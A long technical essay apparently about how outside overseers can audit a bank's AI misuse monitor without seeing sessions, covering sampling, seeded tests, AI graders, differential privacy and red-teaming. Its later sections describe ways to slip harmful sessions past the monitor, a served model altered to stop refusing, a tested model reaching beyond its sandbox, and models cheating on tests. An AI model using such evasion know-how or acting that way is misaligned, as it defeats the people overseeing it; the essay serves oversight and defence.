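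The protocol can work with only 3,000 labels because relevant documents are common, making up almost 7% of the collection in this example. Harmful sessions are a thousand times rarer among the bank's unflagged sessions than relevant documents are among those the software excluded, so a sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions would almost certainly contain no harmful ones. Elusion is also misleading when harm is rare. In the million-session example, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an elusion of only 0.01%, even though its recall would be zero.

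The labeller still works for the interested party, as at the bank. But a judge can punish a lawyer who hides documents, and the opponent may find a hidden email in somebody else's files. A bank that mislabels its own sessions faces less risk, at least until a regulator penalizes mislabelling.

### Sampling by the monitor's scores

Sessions that score just below the monitor's threshold are more likely to be harmful than sessions that score near zero, so the investigators can read more of those near the threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, they must weight each session they read by the number of sessions it represents.

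Suppose 9,910 of the unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and the other 989,000 scored low. Eight of the ten missed sessions are in the first group. If the investigators read 2,500 sessions from the first group and 500 from the second, they will typically find two harmful ones, both in the first group. They read about a quarter of that group, so they count each harmful session they found as about four and estimate that eight were missed. A plain random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of the ten.

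Even if none of the 500 sampled low-scoring sessions turns out to be harmful, the rule of three still allows harm in up to 0.6% of all low-scoring sessions, or about 5,900. The estimate of eight misses therefore depends on the monitor being right about the sessions it scores lowest, which is part of what the overseer wants to test. An attacker who can look harmless will get a low score, so score-weighted sampling helps decide whether to lower the threshold but is poor at finding evasion. Using scores from a second monitor, built differently, would help find sessions that only the first one overlooks.

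The bank may also learn of harm in other ways, such as customers' complaints. If complaints reveal 40 frauds in which a clerk used the model, and the monitor had flagged 30 of them at the time, its recall on such frauds is about 75%. This estimate takes little work and doesn't require reading any more innocent people's sessions. But it covers only frauds that somebody noticed, which may have been the clumsier ones.

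### Seeded tests

If real harmful sessions are too rare to sample, an overseer can use seeded tests, which are items with known correct answers that the overseer places in the monitor's stream to see whether the monitor flags them. The overseer writes these items, so nobody has to read confidential data or dispute the labels.

Suppose the overseer sends 200 invented attempts at account fraud through the bank's system, and the monitor flags 180. Its recall on invented attempts like these is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The overseer would have had to label hundreds of thousands of unflagged sessions to get the same level of assurance by reading them.

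A seeded test measures recall only for the kind of item seeded, so the result supports no conclusion about other frauds, other languages or attempts to build a weapon. If half of the real misuse resembles the tests, and the monitor catches 90% of that half but only 20% of the rest, its overall recall is 55%. An overseer who cannot see the traffic doesn't know the proportions, and should therefore report the results separately for each kind of item. Searching for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet is a separate task, more like attacking the monitor than measuring it.

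The tests also have to be processed in the same way as real sessions. If the operator can tell which accounts belong to the overseer, it could handle them with special care. A monitor that compares sessions over several weeks needs tests that also span several weeks, which are slower to write and harder to make convincing. Running 200 tests would triple the month's harmful sessions and add 180 flags to the investigators' queue of 1,090. Someone has to remove the test flags before calculating precision and before an investigator freezes a test account.

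### Fake bombs at the airport

Airport security has used seeded tests for decades. Real bombs almost never appear in hand luggage, so nobody can judge screeners by how many they find. Software called Threat Image Projection (TIP) occasionally adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

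One analysis tested these scores using 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 (1 would mean no random error), as long as the images were difficult enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted performance in 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is fairly good evidence that planted items can measure the ability to find real ones, though the covert tests were also staged.

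The choice of images matters a great deal. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data and using a large library of threats representative of the items screeners are supposed to find. It also recommends allowing for each image's difficulty, which depends on the angle of the object, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. Similarly, overseers would learn little more about a monitor from forty seeded tests copied from one template than from a single test.

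Screeners who rated a representative sample of projected images found visible artefacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. If an artefact reveals the bomb, the measured hit rate will be too high. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method, and they studied the effect in a simulated screening task with security officers.

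Written tests have the same problem. A language model that invents 200 frauds may give all of them the same tidy phrasing, and a text monitor could learn to recognise that phrasing. A partial remedy is to follow TIP, in which only the threat is artificial and the bag is real. A program running inside the bank could insert an invented fraud into a copy of a real clerk's session, without showing the session to anyone outside. The monitor might still recognise the inserted text, for example if its spelling were better than the clerk's.

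### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* explains that US law bars companies from testing AI models with child sexual abuse images, including simulated ones. The overseer of a monitor that looks for these images therefore needs help from a body that may lawfully hold them.

OpenAI had that help for the image classifier it released in November 2026, which it offers free to vetted organisations. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes how a partnership with NCMEC let the company train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) then published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs. Publishing one is unusual in this field. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for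 Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images and notes that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results.

The card's most important result is that the classifier's main signal caught only about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A single average could have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the test images were tagged Black and the classifier caught 88% of the others, it would still catch about 85% overall. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such figures. They also say that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's image database, probably perform differently.

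The test set also has to be "true to life", which is difficult to check. A test set built from past cases includes only abuse that somebody found. If investigators have tended to overlook some kinds of image, the test set will contain few of them, and recall on those kinds will remain unknown.

The card rightly evaluates live use separately from the tests on stored images, because the share of abusive images is very different. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that, on images users upload, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, since the same number of correct flags among 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision. For example, if 100 of the old tool's 1,000 flags were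 correct, about 100 of the new one's 520 would be, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

This kind of comparison is useful to an overseer because people only have to review the images that the two tools flag, which they may lawfully look at. It leaves out whatever both tools miss. Two tools that find "roughly the same number" of abusive images could each be finding 100 out of 110 or 100 out of 1,000.

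Early users also reported figures, but each measured something different. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That is a precision, but only for the flags the classifier was surest of. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a recall for one kind of image. Because the measures differ, these figures don't show that the classifier works nearly four times better at SafetyKit than at invideo AI.

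### Correcting for an AI grader's mistakes

An overseer who knows how often an AI grader, such as the auditor in a box, makes mistakes can use a formula from 1978 to correct the grader's total.

The formula uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the grader marks harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it marks harmless. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the items a grader marks harmful consist of the harmful ones it recognises plus the harmless ones it gets wrong:

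observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads all 1,090 flags and marks 131 of them, or 12%, as harmful. The uncorrected estimate of the monitor's precision is then 12%. Correcting for the grader's errors gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%. The uncorrected estimate is too high by almost half because harmless flags greatly outnumber harmful ones, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of the harmless flags as harmful.

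In practice, the overseer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of items that humans have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates, and a method for choosing which items to label to make the interval shorter. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the grader is barely better than a coin toss and the denominator is 0.10, so any error in the observed rate is multiplied by ten. Reusing one calibration set assumes that the grader behaves the same way everywhere, but a grader calibrated on a retail bank's sessions may make more mistakes at an investment bank.

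The correction fails badly on missed cases, even with an excellent grader. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and it reads all 998,910 unflagged sessions, of which ten are harmful. It marks nine of the ten, along with 999 harmless ones. If the overseer knows the specificity exactly, the formula returns ten. But suppose the 99.9% comes from a calibration set in which the grader wrongly marked five of 5,000 harmless sessions. That result is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 99.77% to 99.97%, and the answer depends almost entirely on which value the overseer uses:

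| Specificity the overseer assumes | Estimated missed sessions |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | About 565 |
| 99.9% | 10 |
| 99.8% | About −1,100 |

The formula subtracts one number near 1,000 from another to find a difference of nine. Measuring the specificity precisely enough to estimate the number of missed sessions to within ten would take nearly 40 million human labels, about forty times the number of sessions the service handles in a month.

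Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Humans label a small random sample, the grader labels everything, and the humans' result is adjusted by how the grader's marks in the sample differ from its marks overall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes a refined version, PPI++, as:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in sample)

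Suppose the investigators find 16 harmful sessions among 200 flags, or 8%. The grader marks 25 of the same 200 as harmful, or 12.5%, but only 12% of all 1,090 flags, so the sample apparently contained slightly more suspicious-looking sessions than usual. With λ set to 1, the full difference of 0.5 percentage points is subtracted from the investigators' 8%, giving an estimate of 7.5%. λ is chosen to make the estimate vary as little as possible from sample to sample. For a useless grader, λ would be near zero, and the human result would stay almost unchanged. But among the unflagged sessions, a human sample of 3,000 would usually contain no harmful ones, and such a sample would provide no information about which harmful sessions the grader overlooks.

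An AI grader is more useful there for finding cases than for estimating a rate. In the example, it reduces 998,910 unflagged sessions to 1,008, which two of the bank's investigators could read in about two weeks. They would find nine real cases that the monitor had missed. The overseer would then know that the monitor's recall was at most 90 out of 99, or 91%, and the engineers could learn from the nine examples if the bank agreed to share them. The investigators would still miss the tenth case, which both the monitor and the grader had classified as ordinary, and any others like it.

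## Keeping audit results from revealing the data

The bank's investigators send the overseer totals instead of sessions, but a total can still identify somebody. Suppose a report breaks down the month's confirmed fraud flags by branch and language, and one line reads "Leeds, Portuguese: 1". If only one clerk in Leeds writes in Portuguese, everybody at the branch knows whose flag it was.

The usual remedy is to leave out figures for any group below a minimum size, but readers can often work out a missing figure from the others. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example. If 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even if the company withheld that figure. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes a person,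 a small group or an organisation.

Two successive reports can reveal more than either alone. Suppose the bank reports 14 flags at a branch with ten clerks. One clerk leaves, the bank reruns the report without that clerk's sessions, and the total drops to 11. Both totals could pass a minimum-size rule, but the difference shows that the clerk who left had three flags.

### What an alert gives away

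Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity. If there were 12 categories and four severities, each alert could take 48 values, or about 5.6 bits of information. An alert that arrives immediately also shows when the session took place. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the time could add as much as 10.5 bits, nearly twice as much as the category and severity together.

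At a law firm, an alert marked "financial crime, high" at 2:40 a.m. might be enough to identify the client, at least for someone who knows which partner was working late. OpenAI's staff probably wouldn't know that, but an opponent who obtained the alert log through a court might.

The operator can send alerts in a daily batch or merge rare categories into broader ones. Both make the alerts less useful. An alert about a stolen password, for example, is much less useful the next morning. Sending messages of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, some of them empty, would hide the alerts from anyone watching the network but not from the recipient.

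### Differential privacy

For totals, differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what readers already know. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of any published result. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit, and it can be zero. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a given session in the data as without it. A reader who started out 50% sure the session was there could end up at most 62% sure. At ε = 6, that maximum rises to 99.8%.

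Removing one flagged session always changes an exact count, so an exact count can't meet this standard and the program has to add random noise. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the largest change that one record could make to the count, divided by ε. One session can change a count of flags by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

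If the true count is 90 confirmed flags, the published figure will fall between 84 and 96 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes. For a subgroup with three flags, the range is −3 to 9, and about one time in nine the published figure will be zero or less. This imprecision protects the clerk in Leeds, but it would also stop an overseer from noticing that the monitor treated Portuguese speakers badly.

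The noise also makes it harder to estimate the monitor's errors. In the earlier example, the investigators read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found none harmful, which ruled out a rate of missed harm above about 0.1%. If the overseer sees a count of zero after noise is added at ε = 0.5, the investigators may have found a few harmful sessions that the noise cancelled out. The overseer can then rule out only rates above about 0.2%, and the lowest recall still possible falls from 8% to about 4%. Results from seeded tests don't need noise, because the invented sessions contain nobody's data.

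### Whose privacy, and over how long

So far the protected unit has been a single session, but an AI company that publishes figures covering many customers may have promised to protect each customer as a whole. If one customer can contribute up to 50 flags, removing that customer can change the count by 50, so the noise scale rises to 50 / 0.5 = 100, which is enough to hide a true count of 90.

Capping what each customer contributes can reduce the noise. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes DP-SPIN, which can scale down each user's total contribution to a fixed limit before adding it to the rest. With a limit of five flags, the noise scale would be 10 instead of 100. But a customer with 50 flags would then count as having only five, and that may be the customer the overseer most needs to know about.

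Repeated reports also weaken privacy. Under basic composition, the budgets add, so twelve monthly reports on the same people at ε = 0.5 come to ε = 6. Privacy weakens because each report has fresh noise, and averaging the reports cancels much of it. If a subgroup had three flags every month, the average of twelve noisy reports would have a standard deviation of only 0.8, and a reader could be fairly sure that the true figure was not zero. Keeping the whole year within ε = 0.5 would require noise of scale 24 in each report.

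| What ε = 0.5 covers | Noise scale | Likely published figure if the truth is 90 | If the truth is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 2 | 84 to 96 | −3 to 9 |
| One clerk for a year, with at most one flag a month | 24 | 18 to 162 | −69 to 75 |
| One customer with up to 50 flags, in a single report | 100 | −210 to 390 | −297 to 303 |

If the protected unit is a session, the monthly budgets don't add, because each session appears in only one month's report. A company could truthfully advertise ε = 0.5 per session while a clerk who works there all year has much weaker protection. Overseers given a value of ε should ask what unit it protects and over what period.

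Differential privacy works badly for individual alerts. At ε = 0.5, the simplest method would correctly report whether the monitor had flagged a session only 62% of the time. In the example of a million sessions a month, it would produce about 377,000 false alerts each month.

### Simulated audits with noisy or incomplete data

How much the noise matters depends on how many people an audit covers. *Access Denied*, by Zaccour, Binns and Rocher at Oxford (2025), simulated audits of two models. One predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which of 221,702 people in New York State had public health insurance. The auditor had to check whether each model treated racial groups differently.

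In some simulations, the auditor saw only counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, with Laplace noise added. The researchers recorded how often the auditor's estimates fell within the 95% range from an audit of the full data without noise. These are the results for cases that they had altered to contain a large racial gap:

| Model and number of people audited | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
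|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Reoffending, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Reoffending, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance, 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

With the full data, noise at ε = 0.5 did no measurable harm. With 1,000 people, most estimates missed the range, though the noise was only partly to blame. Even without noise, samples of about 2,000 people from the insurance data gave an estimate within the range only 20% of the time. (For cases with a small gap, the published figures are identical at 5,000 and 1,000 people, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

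Zaccour and colleagues nevertheless consider ε = 0.5 adequate for 1,000 people, because an estimate can fall outside the range and still show which group is worse off. That is reasonable when the gap between groups is large. But when they tested a small gap without noise, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as worse off, and adding noise is unlikely to help.

*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023), a proposal for auditing social media platforms, calculates that for one measure of fairness, protecting privacy typically requires four times as many samples, and at most 6.34 times as many. A large platform can probably supply them, but a bank with 100 harmful sessions a month would need four months to supply 400.

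Missing values in individual records made estimates less accurate than moderate noise did. When the auditor had individual records and the model's predictions, but 1% of the values in the most important columns were missing for the disadvantaged group, only 72% of estimates on average fell within the range. Synthetic records, generated to resemble the real ones, hid large disparities almost completely. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the researchers' plain-language summary, adds that totals alone don't let auditors investigate why a disparity exists. It calls for companies to publish such totals as a minimum and still give auditors access to individual records.

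### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Counting requires someone to decide in advance what to count, but AI companies also want to discover uses of their models that they haven't thought of, without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to do this. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, and a second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group. A third model then rates the summaries for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those with low ratings. An early audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the summaries, but none of these steps provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

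*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Google researchers that groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. Since that model never receives a conversation, it can't repeat one, even if someone has hidden instructions to do so in the text.

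The guarantee removes a lot of detail. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics that a simplified copy of Clio had found. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of groups had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting used a total ε of 5, summed across the budgets for grouping, group sizes, keywords and the keyword list. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated both kinds poorly in a separate test, with averages below 1.4 out of 5.

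Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. Small topics are probably the most vulnerable, and misuse that accounts for 100 sessions in a million is a very small topic.

### How well the summaries protect people

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to make its summaries expose one user. They mixed the chats of 100 invented patients, who were the targets, with 1,000 real chats. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed without seeing the summaries. A more cautious version of the attack answered only when a summary seemed to reveal the disease, and with Claude models those answers were always right. When there were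 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version still exposed 2% of the patients.

In these tests, Clio's privacy rater flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease, across four families of models, and it gave more than half of them the top rating. Urania did better even at ε = 25, which is a very weak guarantee in theory. At that setting, the cautious attack was right in 15% to 51% of its answers, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Kairouz also helped to write *Urania*, so this comparison isn't fully independent.

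Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, it published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the published summaries and couldn't identify any users, though they linked one summary to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic.

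Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the study's design, and that the Imperial test didn't cover such people. Anthropic's argument about sampling is fairly convincing for Claude's public traffic. It would be much weaker for a bank with far less traffic, where a clerk could plant sessions and an audit might include every session.

Summaries can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford group because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased. It also warns that Claude will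 find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to, and it advises against using the groups of conversations to estimate how common a harm is.

Google has used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. That is a very strong privacy guarantee, but it applies to each conversation, not to everything a person wrote. The researchers couldn't check the classifications by reading the conversations either, so they treat the results as a guide to direction and rough order.

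Two newer systems address some of Urania's weaknesses. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want answered. It classifies each conversation in several ways and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same combinations of categories as the real data. On a public collection of chats, answers based on SHIP to questions with definite answers were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method. An overseer could use such a table to see which kinds of work produce which alerts. Because the noise removes rare categories, SHIP uses a language model to suggest ones that may be missing. This could keep a row in the table for a rare kind of fraud, but the number in that row would still be mostly noise.

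DP-SPIN counts concepts from a list fixed in advance, while Urania forms new groups for each analysis. With a fixed list, an overseer could compare the months before and after an update to the monitor. DP-SPIN also rejects claims in the written summary that the published figures don't support. As Razeghi notes, this check shows only that the summary matches the noisy figures, not that it is correct about the original records.

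### Testing a privacy claim

A program can provide less privacy than its makers promise. For example, a programmer might set the noise to protect one session when the contract requires protecting a whole customer. If that customer has 50 flags, noise of scale 2 gives ε = 25 instead of 0.5. A proof sets an upper limit on ε if the software meets the proof's assumptions. An audit uses experiments to find a lower limit.

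The auditor invents a distinctive record, called a canary, and runs the program many times, sometimes with the canary in the data and sometimes without. After each run, the auditor looks only at the output and guesses whether the canary was there. The true positive rate is how often the auditor says "yes" when it was, and the false positive rate is how often the auditor says "yes" when it wasn't. If S is the set of outputs that lead the auditor to say "yes", the definition of differential privacy requires:

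true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Rearranging this gives the lower limit:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose the true positive rate is 20%, the false positive rate is 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. At the same false positive rate, a program with ε = 1 would have a true positive rate of at most 2.7%.

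That calculation ignores sampling error. If the rates came from 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, the auditor could still say with 95% confidence that ε was at least about 2.3. With 100 runs of each kind, this lower bound would drop to about 0.8, and the auditor couldn't reject the claim.

An auditor can easily repeat a simple count 2,000 times, but training a model that many times takes a lot of computation. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a result from a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the data. After the run, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip the doubtful ones. If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who got 800 out of 1,000 guesses right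 could conclude that ε was at least about 1.25.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4, and found that it was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere between the two, since the proof may overstate the leakage, or a better auditor might have guessed more accurately.

Later work has tried to narrow such gaps. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor is given several sets of canaries and must identify the one used from each set. It also studies auditors who can add records but see only the finished model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) is another attempt to improve single-run audits.

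*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit that needs no canaries, so it can begin after a model's release. The auditor compares records known to be in the data with records known not to be, and corrects for differences between the two sets. Without this correction, if all the included records were from 2025 and all the others from 2026, the auditor could tell them apart by date even if the model leaked nothing. The method suits an outside overseer of sealed data less well than canaries do, because it uses real records, so the bank would have to run the test itself. Anyone can invent canaries, and the bank can add them to a copy of the month's sessions so that they don't distort the published totals.

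An audit of this kind can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, since a low result may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. Liu and colleagues tested a simplified copy of Clio with a membership guess of this sort. Annamalai and colleagues describe that attack as mostly ineffective, but their own attack extracted diseases from the summaries, so anyone who had relied on the earlier test might have decided that Clio was safe when it was leaking data.

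The result also does not show whether the monitor works. A program that ignored the sessions and published random numbers would have an ε of exactly zero, so no audit could find a privacy fault in it.

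## Attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses

Seeded tests measure how often a monitor catches the kinds of misuse its overseer already has in mind. In red-teaming, testers look for the kinds the monitor misses by playing the attacker. They try many ways of getting a harmful session past it and report what worked, so that the engineers can fix the weaknesses.

Red-teamers usually start by reading real traffic, which teaches them how people write, what ordinary work looks like and which tricks attackers already use. At the bank they can't read the traffic. They can still attack version 7 of the monitor as much as they like, since they write the inputs themselves, but they have to guess what a dishonest clerk or a thief would try.

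### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can find many weaknesses by changing a single feature of a session and checking whether the monitor's verdict changes. Suppose the monitor flags 180 of 200 invented frauds, but only 120 after the testers translate them all into Portuguese. Only the language changed, so the monitor is weaker at catching fraud in Portuguese. The overseer needs only one figure from the bank, the number of sessions in Portuguese, to find out how much that matters.

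| Possible weakness | What the testers change | What the overseer would ask the bank or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and dialects | The language of the same fraud | How many sessions are in each language |
| Long sessions | The amount of ordinary work around the same harmful request | How long real sessions are |
| Jobs spread over time | The number of days between related sessions | How many days of sessions the monitor can compare |
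| Claims of permission | Whether the session mentions an approved security test | How often the bank runs such tests |
| Instructions aimed at the monitor | Whether the text tries to influence whoever reviews it | Nothing, since any success is serious |
| Software failures | Whether the monitor is idle, overloaded or restarting | What happens to a session that nobody screened |

Testers should record scores as well as verdicts. If a change lowers a fraud's score from 0.99 to 0.91 and the threshold is 0.90, the monitor still flags it, but it might miss the fraud after a slightly larger change. The engineers need the exact sessions that got through, but a published report can name the class of weakness without including a working example.

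### Attacks based on published cases

Public threat reports are the easiest source of realistic attacks. For example, Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Testers could write a group of linked sessions with the same structure as that operation, using invented companies and fake passwords, and see whether the monitor connects the sessions.

Accidents can also suggest tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making the task impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Testers could give the bank's AI agent an impossible task in a closed environment and, if the agent goes beyond its instructions, check whether the monitor notices.

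The monitor's engineers read the same reports as the testers. If they trained version 7 on a published case, catching that case is little evidence that it can catch new attacks. Testers should therefore keep a separate score for cases that appeared after version 7's training ended. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 older cases and 28 of 50 newer ones will probably catch closer to 56% than 90% of next month's attacks.

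Published cases also come from attackers who were caught, so they may leave out methods that go undetected. AISI faced a similar problem when it built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests. It estimated the monitor's miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. Unlike overseers who cannot see the data, AISI could read its own records to look for more examples.

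### A copy of the monitor in a laboratory

Testing the live monitor is slow, and every test attack it flags goes into the bank's queue. Testing a copy in a laboratory avoids both problems. Testers can set the copy's clock forward, so that an attack spread over forty days takes minutes, and a second AI model can write thousands of variations on each attack. The bank loses no privacy, because none of its sessions are in the laboratory.

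The copy that testers attack has to match the live monitor, including its threshold and instructions, and comparing hashes can confirm that it does. Attackers could practise on a stolen copy until they found something that worked, so an operator may reasonably insist that testers use the copy only on the operator's premises.

A laboratory copy also lacks the bank's stored sessions, network and other software, so testers should repeat some of the attacks on the live system. Regular repeats can also reveal that someone has replaced the monitor's model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced a model the company was serving with a copy altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. The copy was in use for about 53 hours. It did as well as the original on two tests of general ability, but on one set of 100 harmful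 prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1. Ten harmful prompts would almost certainly have revealed the change, which a daily check of general ability would have missed.

### Synthetic stand-ins for the sealed sessions

Invented attacks need to be set among realistic routine work. If every test session contains only a fraud, the testers won't learn whether the monitor can detect one amid a clerk's ordinary work. A program can generate artificial sessions that resemble the bank's real ones without copying any of them.

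In 2019, Augenstein and colleagues used an early version of this idea to diagnose a phone-keyboard bug from generated text. They had planted the bug themselves in 10% of the sentences in a collection of posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The privacy guarantee was fairly weak (ε = 9.22).

In their other experiment, the researchers imagined a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A faulty update swapped light and dark in the images on half the phones, and the app on those phones began misreading most of the handwriting. The researchers trained one image generator on data from users for whom the app worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. The two generators' images showed the inversion clearly, even though the characters were poorly drawn. After fixing the bug, they retrained the generators and confirmed that the difference had gone.

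An overseer could use the same comparison on a monitor, for example by training one generator on sessions whose flags the bank confirmed and another on sessions whose flags it dismissed. But with only 3,400 simulated users, the cheque experiment had an ε of about ten million, which is too high to protect anyone. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that two million users would bring it down to between 1.48 and 2.38. *GS-WGAN* (2020) repeated the debugging task with better images and an ε about 10,000 times smaller. This improved the method, but an ε of about a thousand is still too high to give a small group usable protection.

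Private Evolution, which Zinan Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an existing model that has no access to the private data instead of training a generator on them. To imitate the bank's sessions, the model would first invent perhaps 2,000 of its own. For each real session, a program inside the bank would add a vote to the invented session most like it, and then add noise to the totals. The program would draw a new set of 2,000 in proportion to the noisy votes, so popular sessions would appear several times and unpopular ones would disappear. The model would then write variations on the remaining sessions, and the process would repeat. On a standard collection of small photographs, Private Evolution achieved a quality at ε = 0.67 that the best earlier method had reached only at ε = 32.

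The voting works much better for ordinary work than for misuse. If 100 sessions in a million are harmful, they account for 0.01% of the votes. Even if all those votes went to the same invented session, it would be missing from the next set of 2,000 about four times out of five. Running the method on only the 1,090 flagged sessions would raise the harmful share to 8%, but the monitor already catches the harmful sessions in that group. So testers can use synthetic sessions as the harmless background, but they still have to supply the attacks.

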